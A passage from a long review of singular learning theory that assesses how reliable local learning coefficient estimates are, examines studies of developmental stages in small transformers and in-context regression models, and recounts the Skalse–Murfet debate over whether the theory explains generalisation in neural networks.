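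Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers, and plain SGLD, the one in the original algorithm, did poorly. Every sampler gave estimates that were right on average at some step size, but with plain SGLD a significant fraction of the chains broke down at those step sizes. Plain SGLD also consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate settings, though it was accurate at the typical ones. Two variants that adapt the step to each parameter, using methods from the optimisers RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and their estimates varied less, but they overestimated the LLC at the typical settings. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommended the RMSProp variant, partly because its failures are easy to spot. When the step is too large, it returns values far above d/2, the theoretical maximum.

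All of this concerns linear networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland wrote that linear networks may not capture every form of degeneracy. Progress on finding exact values for other networks has been slow. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for some non-linear networks, which researchers can use as a partial check on estimates. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finds the exact value, but only for models with two parameters.

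### What throws the estimate off

In Lau and his co-authors' experience the step size matters most. If it is too small, the chain doesn't get far enough from its starting point and the estimate comes out low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or the chain diverges. They recommended calculating how often the Metropolis-adjusted method would have accepted the steps, and aiming for 90 to 95 per cent. (Their guide advises a larger step when the rate is below that range, which looks like a slip, since a low rate is a sign of large numerical errors.)

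Too few steps also give a low estimate. The chain starts at or near the bottom of a valley, and the recorded loss climbs until the chain has spread out. Lau and his co-authors advised running the chain until the loss is flat, because even a slow upward drift can mean that the estimate is far too low.

No theorem guarantees that a chain will ever spread out correctly. Hitchcock and Hoogland reviewed the existing proofs for SGLD and found that they assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance, which linear networks with more than one layer violate. In the w⁴ valley, for example, the gradient is 4w³, so a downhill step subtracts c × 4w³ from w, for some constant c. Once w² exceeds 1/(2c), the step overshoots the minimum and leaves w further from it than before, and the next step overshoots by more. Given enough time, the noise will carry a chain that far. Hitchcock and Hoogland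 say that explaining why short local chains work is an open theoretical problem.

The pull causes a subtler error. Take one direction in which the excess loss is (h/2)w², where h is the curvature. This direction should add 1/2 to the LLC, but with the pull it adds only

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

A direction's contribution falls to half its proper size when its curvature h equals γ/(nβ), and flatter directions contribute less. With a million examples and γ = 1, that threshold is about 0.000014, so nearly every direction with any curvature counts in full. A strong pull and a small multiplier raise the threshold, so the estimate reflects only the steeper directions.

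If the starting point isn't a minimum, the chain can reach points with lower loss, and the estimate can turn negative. The true LLC is never negative, so *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) treats a negative estimate as a sign that training stopped short of a minimum. Lau and his co-authors had warned that the estimate can be negative even at a true minimum, if the chain moves into a region of lower loss.

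Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculated the size of this effect for a loss with no curvature. If the gradient has length g, the estimate is −(nβ)²g²/γ. With a million examples and γ = 1, a gradient of only 0.0001 would give an estimate of about −52. Real valleys curve upwards, which limits the error, but the formula shows how sensitive the textbook settings are to a small remaining slope, which a checkpoint from the middle of training nearly always has.

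Researchers can suppress the slope by strengthening the pull or reducing the multiplier, but both changes also hide the flatter directions. Chen and Murfet (2025) view this compromise more favourably in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They describe β as a "resolution dial" on the landscape and prove that estimates are insensitive to patterns in the data below a certain strength. On this view, an estimate describes how the network has learned a simplified version of its data, and it can be reliable even if the network isn't at a strict minimum for the full data. This helps to explain why estimates made during training are often stable, but it also means that they depend on the resolution the researcher chose.

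### The claim of billions of parameters

In early 2025, Timaeus reviewed its work in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. It said it had scaled its main techniques, including LLC estimation, to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". The worry had been that larger models would need far more samples. Timaeus reported that even for large models "a few hundred samples over a handful of chains" often gave consistent measurements, and called this "a remarkable empirical fact". It credited better memory management and RMSProp-style adaptive step sizes.

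The passage names no model and cites no paper for any of this. The review cites papers for its claim to have verified basic predictions of SLT, but those papers concern small networks.

In October 2025, Urdshals and colleagues published LLC estimates for Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For models with at least a billion parameters, they ran four chains of 100 steps each, so 400 samples were enough to produce an estimate, much as Timaeus had said. This was not an outside test, because four of the five authors worked at Timaeus and Lau had moved to the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the project. Pythia-6.9B appears to be the largest model with a published LLC estimate. Timaeus had planned to reach tens of billions of parameters during 2025, and possibly hundreds of billions.

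The Pythia estimates show that the calculation is feasible for models of this size. It is harder to tell whether the estimates are accurate, because the settings were so different from those Lau and his co-authors had tested on linear networks.

| | Deep linear networks of about 100 million parameters | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| True LLC | Lower bound known | Unknown |
| Steps per chain | 50,000, with the last 5,000 used | 100 |
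| Multiplier nβ | About 72,400 | 30 |
| Strength of pull γ | 1 | 300 |
| Curvature at which a direction counts for half (γ/nβ) | About 0.000014 | 10 |

With a multiplier of 30, an LLC estimate of 30 means that the sampled models' loss is higher by 1 on average, which is a large increase for a language model. The theory defines the LLC in the limit of tiny excess losses, so the estimate measures the landscape at a much coarser scale. Urdshals and colleagues wrote that 1/log n, the only setting of β with a theoretical basis, did not give stable estimates in their experiments, and that changing β changes the result when in principle it should not.

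Agreement between chains doesn't show that an estimate is accurate either. All the chains start from the same trained parameters, so after 100 steps they may agree because none of them has gone far. Urdshals and colleagues found some indirect support for the estimates: models with higher estimates were generally harder to compress. But the estimates and the difficulty of compression also both rise during training. They described "several serious problems" with current practice and named the likely gap between estimated and true values as one of their main limitations. Timaeus's claim is therefore well supported if it means that researchers can get repeatable numbers from models with billions of parameters using a tolerable amount of computation. Nobody has shown that those numbers are close to the true LLCs.

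### Absolute values and comparisons

Lau and his co-authors estimated an LLC of about 1,000 for a network with 1.86 million parameters that classifies handwritten digits. A regular model of that size would have a coefficient of about 932,000. The gap is so large that the network is almost certainly far simpler than its parameter count suggests, but nobody can check whether the right figure is 1,000 or 3,000. Most users of the estimator care more about how the estimate changes than about its exact value.

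For the image classifier ResNet18, they therefore compared training runs that differed in one respect, such as the learning rate. They tuned the sampler in a calibration run and used the same settings for every checkpoint in the set. They removed by hand the few chains that still diverged or gave negative estimates. The loss function also has to stay fixed. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which applies the estimator to agents that learn from rewards, uses one loss function to compare models trained under different settings.

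The sampler's error depends on the degeneracy that researchers want to measure, so it doesn't cancel when they compare checkpoints that differ in degeneracy. Plain SGLD underestimates the LLC at very degenerate settings and is accurate at more typical ones. If a network becomes more degenerate during training, the estimated fall in its LLC can therefore exceed the real one. The slope and the size of the weights also change during training, so a fixed pull has different effects early and late.

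Hitchcock and Hoogland took pairs of linear networks and counted how often the estimates ranked them correctly. The RMSProp and Adam variants did better than the other samplers over a wider range of step sizes. When they tracked single components of a small language model through training, the RMSProp variant gave consistent curves, but plain SGLD did not. Comparisons between models of different sizes are riskier because the sampler needs new settings for each size. Urdshals and colleagues used a step size more than 300 times smaller for Pythia-6.9B than for Pythia-14M.

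Cai's work suggests that whether the estimate of λ rises or falls can depend on the method. In theory, λ also equals the variance of the sampled losses multiplied by (nβ)², and the statistician Toru Imai proposed estimating it this way in 2019. This method doesn't require knowing the loss at the minimum, which is ambiguous in the middle of training. But when researchers compute each loss on a small batch, random variation between batches inflates the variance. Cai measured this noise by evaluating the same parameters on several batches, then subtracted it.

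In all five training runs of a small digit classifier, the uncorrected variance fell between the 40th and the 100th pass through the data. The corrected measure dipped in the middle of training and then rose again, and at the 40th pass noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected figure. The standard estimator uses the mean loss, in which batch noise averages out, so this result does not overturn earlier LLC curves. Cai's correction doesn't remove the effect of a slope. On a straight slope, the variance is too high by the same amount that the standard estimate is too low, so researchers can't spot the error by looking for a negative number.

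## Do neural networks learn in the stages the theory predicts?

Murfet and his collaborators tested their conjecture about phase transitions in four papers between 2023 and 2025. The smallest network had 18 parameters, few enough for them to work out its solutions by hand. The largest had about 3 million, so they had to rely on LLC estimates. These networks did pass through recognisable stages during training, but it is much less clear whether SLT explains those stages. By early 2024 the group had changed its claims.

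### A network small enough to solve

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies the toy model from the Berkeley meeting. The network compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. In each training example, only one of the six is non-zero, with a value between 0 and 1.

The network stores each of the six features as an arrow in a plane. To reconstruct a feature, it measures how far the compressed point lies along that feature's arrow, adds an adjustable constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. Six arrows with two coordinates each, plus six constants, make 18 parameters.

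The important solutions are regular polygons. In the 6-gon, the arrows point to the corners of a hexagon and the network represents all six features, with some interference between neighbours. In the 5-gon, five arrows form a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth feature. A variant called 5+ also ignores the sixth feature but always outputs its average value, 1/12. Chen and colleagues proved that the loss landscape is level at each of these points, so training can linger there. They also calculated the loss and the exact learning coefficient at each point.

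| Solution | Learning coefficient λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5+ | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

You can get these values of λ by counting the directions that affect the loss, each of which contributes 1/2. The 6-gon has 17 out of 18, because rotating the whole figure doesn't change the loss. The 5-gon has 14, because the two coordinates of the ignored arrow and its constant can also vary within limits without changing the loss.

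In a network this small, researchers can sample the Bayesian posterior itself with a well-tested Monte Carlo method. The free energy formula predicted that the posterior would move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at about 600 examples, and Chen and colleagues saw it move between 600 and 700. Below 400 examples they had trouble telling the polygons apart, and they warned against reading much into the agreement there. The result was a success for the theory, given that the group had earlier doubted it would see such jumps even in toy systems.

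They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. In one set of runs, they started close to a four-sided solution because that made transitions easier to see. In another, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The loss curves plateaued at the loss values of the polygons they had catalogued, and when the loss dropped from one plateau to the next, the estimated LLC jumped. So the same solutions appear as stages in both Bayesian learning and SGD training, at least in this network.

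The transitions between solutions matched less well. SGD never went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the transition that Chen and colleagues had confirmed in the posterior. It went from the 5-gon to 5+ instead. The posterior puts little probability on 5+, because the 6-gon has the same λ and a lower loss, which makes it more probable, to leading order, at every n. 5+ does eventually become more probable than the 5-gon, but only after the 6-gon is more probable than either. Chen and colleagues still count this as a Bayesian transition, since their definition covers any two regions that swap places in the ranking, even if both hold almost no probability.

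Chen and colleagues used that definition to propose the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", that a Bayesian transition underlies each transition in SGD training, which Murfet defended on LessWrong the same month. The paper's analysis supported the hypothesis for most of the SGD transitions observed and was inconclusive for two. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why SGD moved from the 5-gon to 5+ and missed the better solution. Chen and colleagues suggested that a barrier or a large distance between two regions could keep SGD from following the posterior.

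### Stages that the loss curve hid

Nobody can list a transformer's solutions in advance, so in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified stages from the LLC first. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the resulting curve, and marked a boundary wherever it went flat. Then they looked for changes in the network between successive boundaries.

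They did this for two networks. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on a subset of the Pile, a large collection of text. It had two layers of attention heads, which determine which earlier parts of a text influence the next prediction, but not the other processing layers that most transformers have. The second network had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression. Each input was a list of examples generated by a hidden linear rule plus noise, and the network had to predict the answer to a new case. To do that well, a network must work out the rule from the examples in its input without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning.

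Both training runs divided into five stages. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.)

| Stage | Training steps | What changed in the network |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use the position of tokens and learned common sequences of three or four |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token began to form; the LLC fell |
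| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| LM5 | from 17,000 | No significant change found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | It learned to predict zero, the average answer, whatever the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | It got worse at inputs of unusual size; the LLC fell |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same trend continued; the LLC fell further |
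| LR5 | from 320,000 | No significant change found |

The loss curve does not clearly show these boundaries in the language model. In the regression model, it shows two of the four, the ends of LR1 and LR2.

The end of LM1 is the most convincing of the hidden boundaries because two separate measurements changed there. Around that point, the model's predictions were closest to simple statistics about pairs of tokens. Hoogland and colleagues also found that deleting the model's information about token positions did no harm before then but made its predictions worse afterwards. The later boundaries are less clear. The heads that would form the induction circuit had already begun to work together in LM2, before their behaviour visibly changed, and the previous-token heads grew stronger through both LM3 and LM4.

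Hoogland and colleagues trained each network from five random starting points. All five language model runs went through stages LM1 to LM4, but LM5 split further in three of them. All five regression runs had the same five stages.

Finding a description for most stages isn't very impressive, because someone who measures enough things will find something that changes during almost any long stretch of training. The descriptions are more credible because Hoogland and colleagues also reported finding nothing in LM5 and LR5. Where the stage boundaries fall also depends on their choices about smoothing, checkpoint spacing, and how flat the curve has to be. Their LLC estimates for the language model used a multiplier of only about 22 and chains of 200 steps, so they describe the landscape coarsely, as the later Pythia estimates do. Even so, estimating the LLC at all the checkpoints took about 200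 hours on an A100 processor.

The LLC may also not be necessary. Measures based on the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, take less compute. In the regression model, they detected only one of the four boundaries. But in a follow-up on the same language model, Hoogland, George Wang and others found that the sum of the curvatures identified similar stages to the LLC, though it was harder to interpret.

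Hoogland and colleagues showed that changes in degeneracy and changes in structure occur together, but they left establishing a causal connection to future work. They titled the paper *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* in 2024. In the title of a February 2025 version, degeneracy "drives" stagewise development. The current title replaces "drives" with "and", which fits the evidence best.

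### Is a developmental stage still a phase transition?

Because of these results, Timaeus switched from the term "phase transitions" to "developmental stages" in February 2024. The 2023 agenda had focused on sudden events between quiet periods, while the new scheme focuses on long stages separated by short pauses. One stage, LR4, lasted 194,000 training steps. Hoogland and colleagues expected changes in larger models to be even more gradual.

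One can defend this as a refinement. SLT does not predict how fast transitions happen in SGD steps, because its transitions happen as the amount of data grows. The agenda's proponents had also promised to find changes that the loss does not show, and a method does this if it finds the end of LM1 without researchers specifying what to look for.

But under the new definition, the 2023 working hypothesis that enough structure forms in phase transitions can't be false, because stages cover the whole of training and every structure therefore forms in one of them. The claim that stage boundaries fall where structure changes could still be false. Hoogland and colleagues reported that the boundaries and the structural changes "roughly coincided".

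The stages with a falling LLC are a bigger problem. In LR3 and LR4, the model kept improving on typical inputs while its LLC fell, which does not meet Murfet's condition for a Bayesian transition. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully explain these stages theoretically. They did find a plausible reason for the fall. Many of the weights that rescale the network's signals before the output shrank to zero, after which many other parameters no longer mattered. That would explain why the network became more degenerate, but not why training moved it in that direction.

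Rising complexity is also awkward evidence for SLT because researchers can derive it in deep linear networks from the dynamics of training, without a posterior or a learning coefficient. They have known for decades that these networks learn in steps, with the loss dropping as the solution becomes more complex. Other groups have also found stages in transformers without using the LLC. Edelman and co-authors saw a similar progression, from simple statistics to induction heads, in transformers trained on random sequences with a simple structure. Angelica Chen, Saphra and others found that two measures of complexity spiked when a language model acquired a kind of syntactic structure. These results make stagewise learning more credible, but they don't test whether the free energy formula explains it. Murfet is a co-author of all four papers that come closest to testing this.

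So the move to developmental stages weakened the 2023 hypothesis. It left a way of measuring training that might be useful even if the explanation behind it is wrong. The next step was to make the measurement finer.

### One attention head at a time

The LLC of a whole network can show when something changes but not where. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, restricted it in two ways and called the results refined LLCs. To measure one attention head, they let the sampler move only that head's weights. To measure one kind of data, they computed the loss on, say, computer code instead of the usual mixture of text. Combining the two restrictions gives a rough measure of how much information one head holds about one kind of data.

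They went back to the 3-million-parameter language model, which has 16 attention heads, and computed a curve for each head over the course of training. The curves start out alike and then separate. When a standard clustering algorithm grouped them by shape, the groups matched what the heads do:

- Two heads attend to the previous token and one to the current token.
- Two are induction heads.
- The other eleven mostly memorise "multigrams", common sequences of tokens that may have gaps in them, such as "prevent ... from".

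In the second layer, multigram heads with higher LLCs had memorised more sequences. Heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or closing a bracket, had lower LLCs, as expected of a measure of complexity. The classification of heads was rough, however. Wang and colleagues switched off one head at a time, looked at the 1,000 tokens whose prediction suffered most, and labelled the head by the kind of pattern that explained the largest share of them. Brackets and similar constructions explained 98 per cent of these tokens for one head labelled "bracket-matching", but only 23 per cent for another.

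The test on computer code is more persuasive, because a prediction came first. At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in the kind of repetition found in code. When they switched it off, the network's predictions that worsened most did tend to involve punctuation and special characters. The head's LLC curve also suggested that it had formed several thousand steps after the other induction head, and switching the heads off separately confirmed this. In the LLC of the whole network, both events had appeared as a single stage, LM4.

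Wang and colleagues' most original finding began with measuring the LLC on both ordinary text and the predictions of a one-layer transformer they had trained. Such a transformer can learn simple multigrams but struggles with those that require combining heads from different layers, so an LLC measured on its predictions should reflect what a head has learned about simple multigrams. In the first-layer multigram heads, this LLC fell relative to the one for ordinary text from about LM3 onwards. This was odd because these heads seemed to be predicting multigrams throughout training.

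Wang and colleagues guessed that the first-layer heads were switching from simple sequences to supporting the second layer on harder ones. One of these heads at first helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient", but by the end of training it helped match brackets instead. To check this, they disturbed only the signal from the first-layer multigram heads to one bracket-matching head in the second layer. From the time when they expected the change of roles, this made the model worse at closing nested brackets. By the end of training, it had only a small effect on brackets that weren't nested. They called the arrangement the multigram circuit, and as far as they knew, nobody had previously found a circuit for nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural language.

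This result supports the modest version of the 2023 agenda, in which measurements during training show researchers when and where to look, better than any other in the four papers. Others had already studied two-layer attention-only transformers closely, yet the refined LLC led to a new finding in one. It only showed where to look, however, and Wang and colleagues needed ordinary interpretability methods to learn what the heads were doing there. They also noted that the sum of curvatures, restricted to single heads, could separate the groups too.

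The curves may also be less reliable than they look. Wang and colleagues could not check their LLC values and relied on them to rank the heads correctly. They used plain SGLD, and Hitchcock and Hoogland found in 2025 that this method gave inconsistent curves for single components of a small language model. When Wang and colleagues measured the whole network on other kinds of data, the fall that marks LM3 came earlier on some of them, at 5,500 to 8,000 steps instead of 6,500 to 8,500. They thought this was probably due to a small change in their sampler settings, not the data.

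### From a general rule to memorised answers

The fourth experiment comes closest of any in these papers to testing the free energy formula on a transformer. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) returned to linear regression in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, using a larger network with 2.65 million parameters. This time they drew the hidden rules from a fixed list of M rules and varied M from 1 to 32,768. They also trained one network with an unlimited supply of new rules.

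A network can do this task in two ways. It can use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates a linear rule from the examples and works for rules the network has never seen. Or it can memorise the list, check how well each rule on it fits the examples, and average the rules, giving more weight to those that fit better. For any finite M, the memorising solution is more accurate on the training data but does worse on new rules.

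Panwar and co-authors had noticed in 2024 that for intermediate M, a network gets better at new rules and then gets worse. Carroll and colleagues reproduced this. With M between 16 and 128, the network approached ridge regression and later moved to the memorising solution. With very few rules, it went straight to memorising. With 362 or more, it reached ridge regression and stayed there until training ended.

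To follow the networks' behaviour, they recorded the predictions of every checkpoint on the same 512 sequences and looked for the directions in which these predictions varied most. The second most important direction turned out to run roughly between the two solutions, although nobody had told the method about them. On a plot of the two leading directions, the paths of the networks bend further towards ridge regression as M grows. (Those two directions account for only 27.5 per cent of the variation, so the plot leaves out a lot.)

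The free energy formula offers an explanation. Suppose the memorising solution has the lower loss and the higher λ. The posterior then prefers ridge regression at first, and the two solutions tie when

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in loss)

A longer list gives the model more to memorise, so λ for the memorising solution should rise. Its advantage in loss should shrink, because ridge regression is nearly optimal when the rules are numerous. Both changes push the tie to a larger n. If M is very small, the memorising solution should have both lower λ and lower loss, so ridge regression should never be favoured. If M is very large, the tie should come too late for a training run of ordinary length. These predictions match the three patterns that Carroll and colleagues observed, in the right order.

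They checked the two parts of the explanation separately. The gap in loss did shrink as M grew. The estimated LLC of the networks that ended up memorising rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the M where the detour begins. The LLC estimates could have come out the other way, which would have counted against the explanation.

Above M = 32, however, the estimated LLC of the memorising networks stopped rising, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. They suggested that these networks might have memorised the list incompletely. They also never estimated the LLC of the memorising solution and the ridge solution at the same M. For ridge regression they used networks trained on a great many rules, assuming that these were much like the state a network passes through at M = 64. The formula also implies that every network trained on a finite list should eventually leave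 ridge regression, but networks above the threshold never did. Carroll and colleagues could not decide whether the cause was too little training, limited capacity, a loss of the ability to change late in training, or a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning.

The explanation also doesn't predict when the switch will happen. The n in the formula is a number of examples in a Bayesian calculation, and nobody knows how to convert training steps into it. Carroll and colleagues wrote of an "as-yet-unknown principle" that resembles Bayesian selection and governs SGD. Until someone states that principle, the formula can predict only the order of events.

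Two competing accounts of similar behaviour do not need a learning coefficient. Both concern a related task, in which networks first classify items from examples and later switch to memorised labels. Nguyen and Reddy argued that networks acquire the in-context method faster. Another group argued that this method is more accurate for rare classes until the network has seen enough of them. Carroll and colleagues presented their own explanation as more general. In its simple form it does not cover grokking, where the later solution is the simpler one, but they thought the smaller terms in the formula might account for that case.

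### The four ways to fail, two years on

The 2023 agenda listed four dangers: transitions might be too rare, too frequent or too large, and structures might be too isolated from one another.

Stages can't be too infrequent by definition, but much can change in a network without affecting the LLC of the whole network. LM5 takes up about two-thirds of the language model's 50,000 training steps. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change during it, but Wang and colleagues found that heads were still changing how they worked together early in that stage. Hoogland and colleagues expected only large-scale changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to show up as separate stages. This is uncomfortably close to the outcome Murfet had worried about in October 2023, in which a few big transitions are obvious and the important changes are hidden in many small ones. The formation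 of induction heads was already a famous example of a big transition before the group began its work.

Some stages in these experiments contained several changes at once. During LM2, the language model learned to use positions, memorised common sequences, and began to form the induction circuit. Refined LLCs are a reasonable answer to this problem, because measuring heads separately divides such a stage into parts, as it did with the two induction heads in LM4.

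The structures depended on each other so much that new ones displaced old ones, as when the first-layer heads lost their simple sequences. This weakens the ambitious hope that the history of transitions could serve as a step-by-step record of the finished network, because the record would have to include structures the network later lost. But it supports Saphra's advice to look at checkpoints, since nobody could have recovered the lost sequences from the final model.

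These experiments were too small to test the remaining danger, that there would be too many transitions. A person can look through 16 curves and notice that two of them differ on computer code, but a large language model can have thousands of attention heads, each with its own turning points on every kind of data. Wang and colleagues offered no way to tell which of those turning points would matter for safety.

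## Does singular learning theory explain why neural networks generalise?

A network generalises if it performs well on data it did not see in training. Hoogland titled his January 2023 exposition *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, and some readers concluded that SLT had explained why networks generalise. That November, Joar Skalse (2023) argued on LessWrong, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, that SLT had not explained this. Skalse had attended the Berkeley meeting and had earlier done research on generalisation.

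A network with 500,000 parameters can fit 50,000 images of handwritten digits in a great many ways, most of which would fail on new images. Researchers can often train the same network to fit both the correct labels on the training images and random labels on the test images, so it can express functions that get the training images right and the new ones wrong. Yet ordinary training rarely finds such a function. Networks must therefore have an inductive bias, which is a tendency to learn some of the functions that fit the data rather than others. Skalse wanted to know where this bias comes from. He added that good performance with unlimited data would need no further explanation, because classical statistics already guarantees that any sufficiently well-behaved learner eventually does well.

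### A model that leans the wrong way

Watanabe proved that the posterior ends up in regions with a low learning coefficient. To get from there to an account of generalisation, one has to add that such regions correspond to simple functions. Skalse objected that nothing in the theory guarantees this, and he gave a counterexample with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

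Suppose the only data point is x = 1, y = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and most people would guess the constant 1. To produce that constant, the last five parameters have to multiply to exactly 1, whereas x⁴ only requires their product to be zero, so one of them can be zero while the other four take any value. There are therefore more parameter settings that nearly fit the data around x⁴, and a Bayesian learner with this model would favour it. Skalse said one could build the same kind of example with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points.

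He also said that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, which isn't quite right. With a single data point, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients, and λ is 1/2 at every setting that fits the point perfectly. With enough data to fix all five coefficients, each contributes 1/2 whether its value is zero or one, so λ is 5/2 for both the constant and x⁴. The two differ in logarithmic terms, which appear where several factors can be zero at once, as in the crossing-lines model. These terms make the volume of nearly optimal settings around x⁴ larger than the volume around the constant, by a factor that grows like the fourth power of log n. So x⁴ is favoured, but by a term that the short form of the free energy formula leaves out.

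The example is easy to repair. Take f(x) = ax⁴ + b³. If the truth is x⁴, the excess loss near the solution behaves like (a − 1)² + b⁶, so λ is 1/2 + 1/6, or 2/3. If the truth is the constant 1, the excess loss behaves like a sum of two squares, so λ is 1. The less natural function, x⁴, now has the lower coefficient, as Skalse wanted. Murfet wasn't sure which solution had the lower coefficient in the original example, but he immediately granted that some model of this kind must exist.

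Skalse argued that inductive bias depends on the prior and on the parameter–function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the parameters, and that SLT "abstracts away from both". Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, was puzzled by this. He pointed out that the learning coefficient, λ, is calculated from the map, the prior and the true distribution, and that Watanabe showed that the expected error of Bayesian prediction on new data approaches λ/n. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because Watanabe's theorems hold for every map that meets their assumptions, including maps that favour silly functions. The theorems alone therefore don't show that neural networks have a good map.

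Skalse's own explanation was that if you choose a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a particular function falls exponentially with its complexity, and that SGD behaves roughly like random sampling from the parameters that fit the data. A commenter replied that this doesn't distinguish networks from other models either, because one can derive an upper limit on the probability of complex functions for any simple map, including polynomials, which often generalise badly. The commenter said an explanation needs to show why networks neglect so few simple functions. Skalse's account therefore has much the same gap as the one based on singular learning theory.

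### What Murfet conceded

Murfet replied that people mean two things by the "generalisation puzzle":

- how it is possible at all for a model with more parameters than it needs to generalise well, when classical versions of Occam's razor such as the BIC imply that it shouldn't;
- why neural networks, among all such models, actually do generalise well on real data.

He said SLT comes close to answering the question of possibility. The digit classifier has 1.86 million parameters and an estimated LLC (λ) of about 1,000. With 50,000 training examples (n), λ/n adds only 0.02 to the loss. If λ were half the number of parameters, as in a regular model, λ/n would be 18.6, far worse than the loss of 2.3 from giving each of the ten digits equal probability.

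Murfet attached conditions even to this. Someone would have to show that the limit of infinite data is a fair guide to real data sets, that error in Bayesian learning corresponds to test error after SGD, and that a technical assumption about the variance of the loss holds in the cases people care about. He didn't personally feel the need to settle these points, because SLT had dispelled the mystery for him, but he hoped others would.

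He said that SLT was "far from resolving" the question of why networks generalise in practice. Any answer has to contain something specific to neural networks, and SLT had only a few such results: old ones on networks with a smooth type of unit, some bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and Aoyagi's forthcoming work on deep linear networks, in which λ stays bounded however many layers one adds. Nobody could say what distinguishes networks from other singular models, or what makes a data set "natural".

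He did claim that the theory makes the question more precise. If one draws a setting from the posterior at random, its expected loss on new data is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and ν is the singular fluctuation. One can then ask why L₀, λ and ν are low for neural networks on natural data. Murfet said he didn't know much about that. Skalse agreed that the reduction was not trivial, though he expected more from studying the parameter–function map directly. As for Murfet's account of what was missing, he said it was exactly his criticism and that he couldn't have put it better.

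They also agreed that λ and ordinary simplicity differ. A function is simple in the ordinary sense, roughly, if a short program computes it. Murfet described λ as the amount of further information needed to turn a nearly right setting of the parameters into a slightly better one. Skalse thought low λ was "almost certainly" correlated with simplicity in neural networks, but denied that the mathematics of SLT explains why.

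One commenter sketched how such a correlation might arise. If a network with four hidden units is learning data generated by a network with three, the spare unit can be switched off or merged with another in many ways, which adds free directions and lowers λ. Larger networks would then easily learn data generated by smaller ones. Skalse replied that this assumes the world resembles a small neural network, which is close to assuming that the bias of networks suits the world. That seems right, although the assumption is definite enough that researchers could test it.

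The remaining dispute was about how SLT had been presented. Skalse pointed to a line in Hoogland's exposition that linked complex singularities, fewer parameters, simpler functions and better generalisation with double-headed arrows, and to the title of Carroll's post, *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*. Carroll answered that hardly anyone had heard of SLT when he wrote the post, so he had preferred to catch readers' attention and put the qualifications further down. Murfet defended both texts as correct in context, but called the criticism of how SLT had been presented on LessWrong "fair". He had met people at the Berkeley meeting and elsewhere who believed that SLT had somehow settled why networks generalise, and he said that where the messaging misled people, it did the research a disservice. He wrote that, for now, he saw SLT's value in understanding "phase transitions and emergent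 structure", which might eventually lead back to generalisation.

Many people in AI safety had come to SLT through those expositions, which presented generalisation as the reason to care about it. Once Murfet had withdrawn the claim that SLT already explained generalisation, the case for the programme depended on phase transitions, a term that Timaeus dropped three months later. A funder who read only the 2023 expositions would have rated the theory's achievements more highly than its leading advocate did.

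Nor did the distinction stick. When Filan interviewed Murfet in May 2024, the episode description on AXRP claimed only that SLT "may help answer" what sorts of models get learned. But in AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), recorded a year after the exchange with Skalse, Hoogland introduced SLT as a theory that "answers some questions around generalization", including why networks generalise as well as they do, and said that this opened the way to applications in safety testing. Whoever summarised his September 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, for the website of the research organisation FAR.AI went further and wrote that SLT "explains why neural networks generalize". (A second summary of the same talk has the theory only seeking to understand and predict generalisation.)

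### Kosoy's two missing pieces

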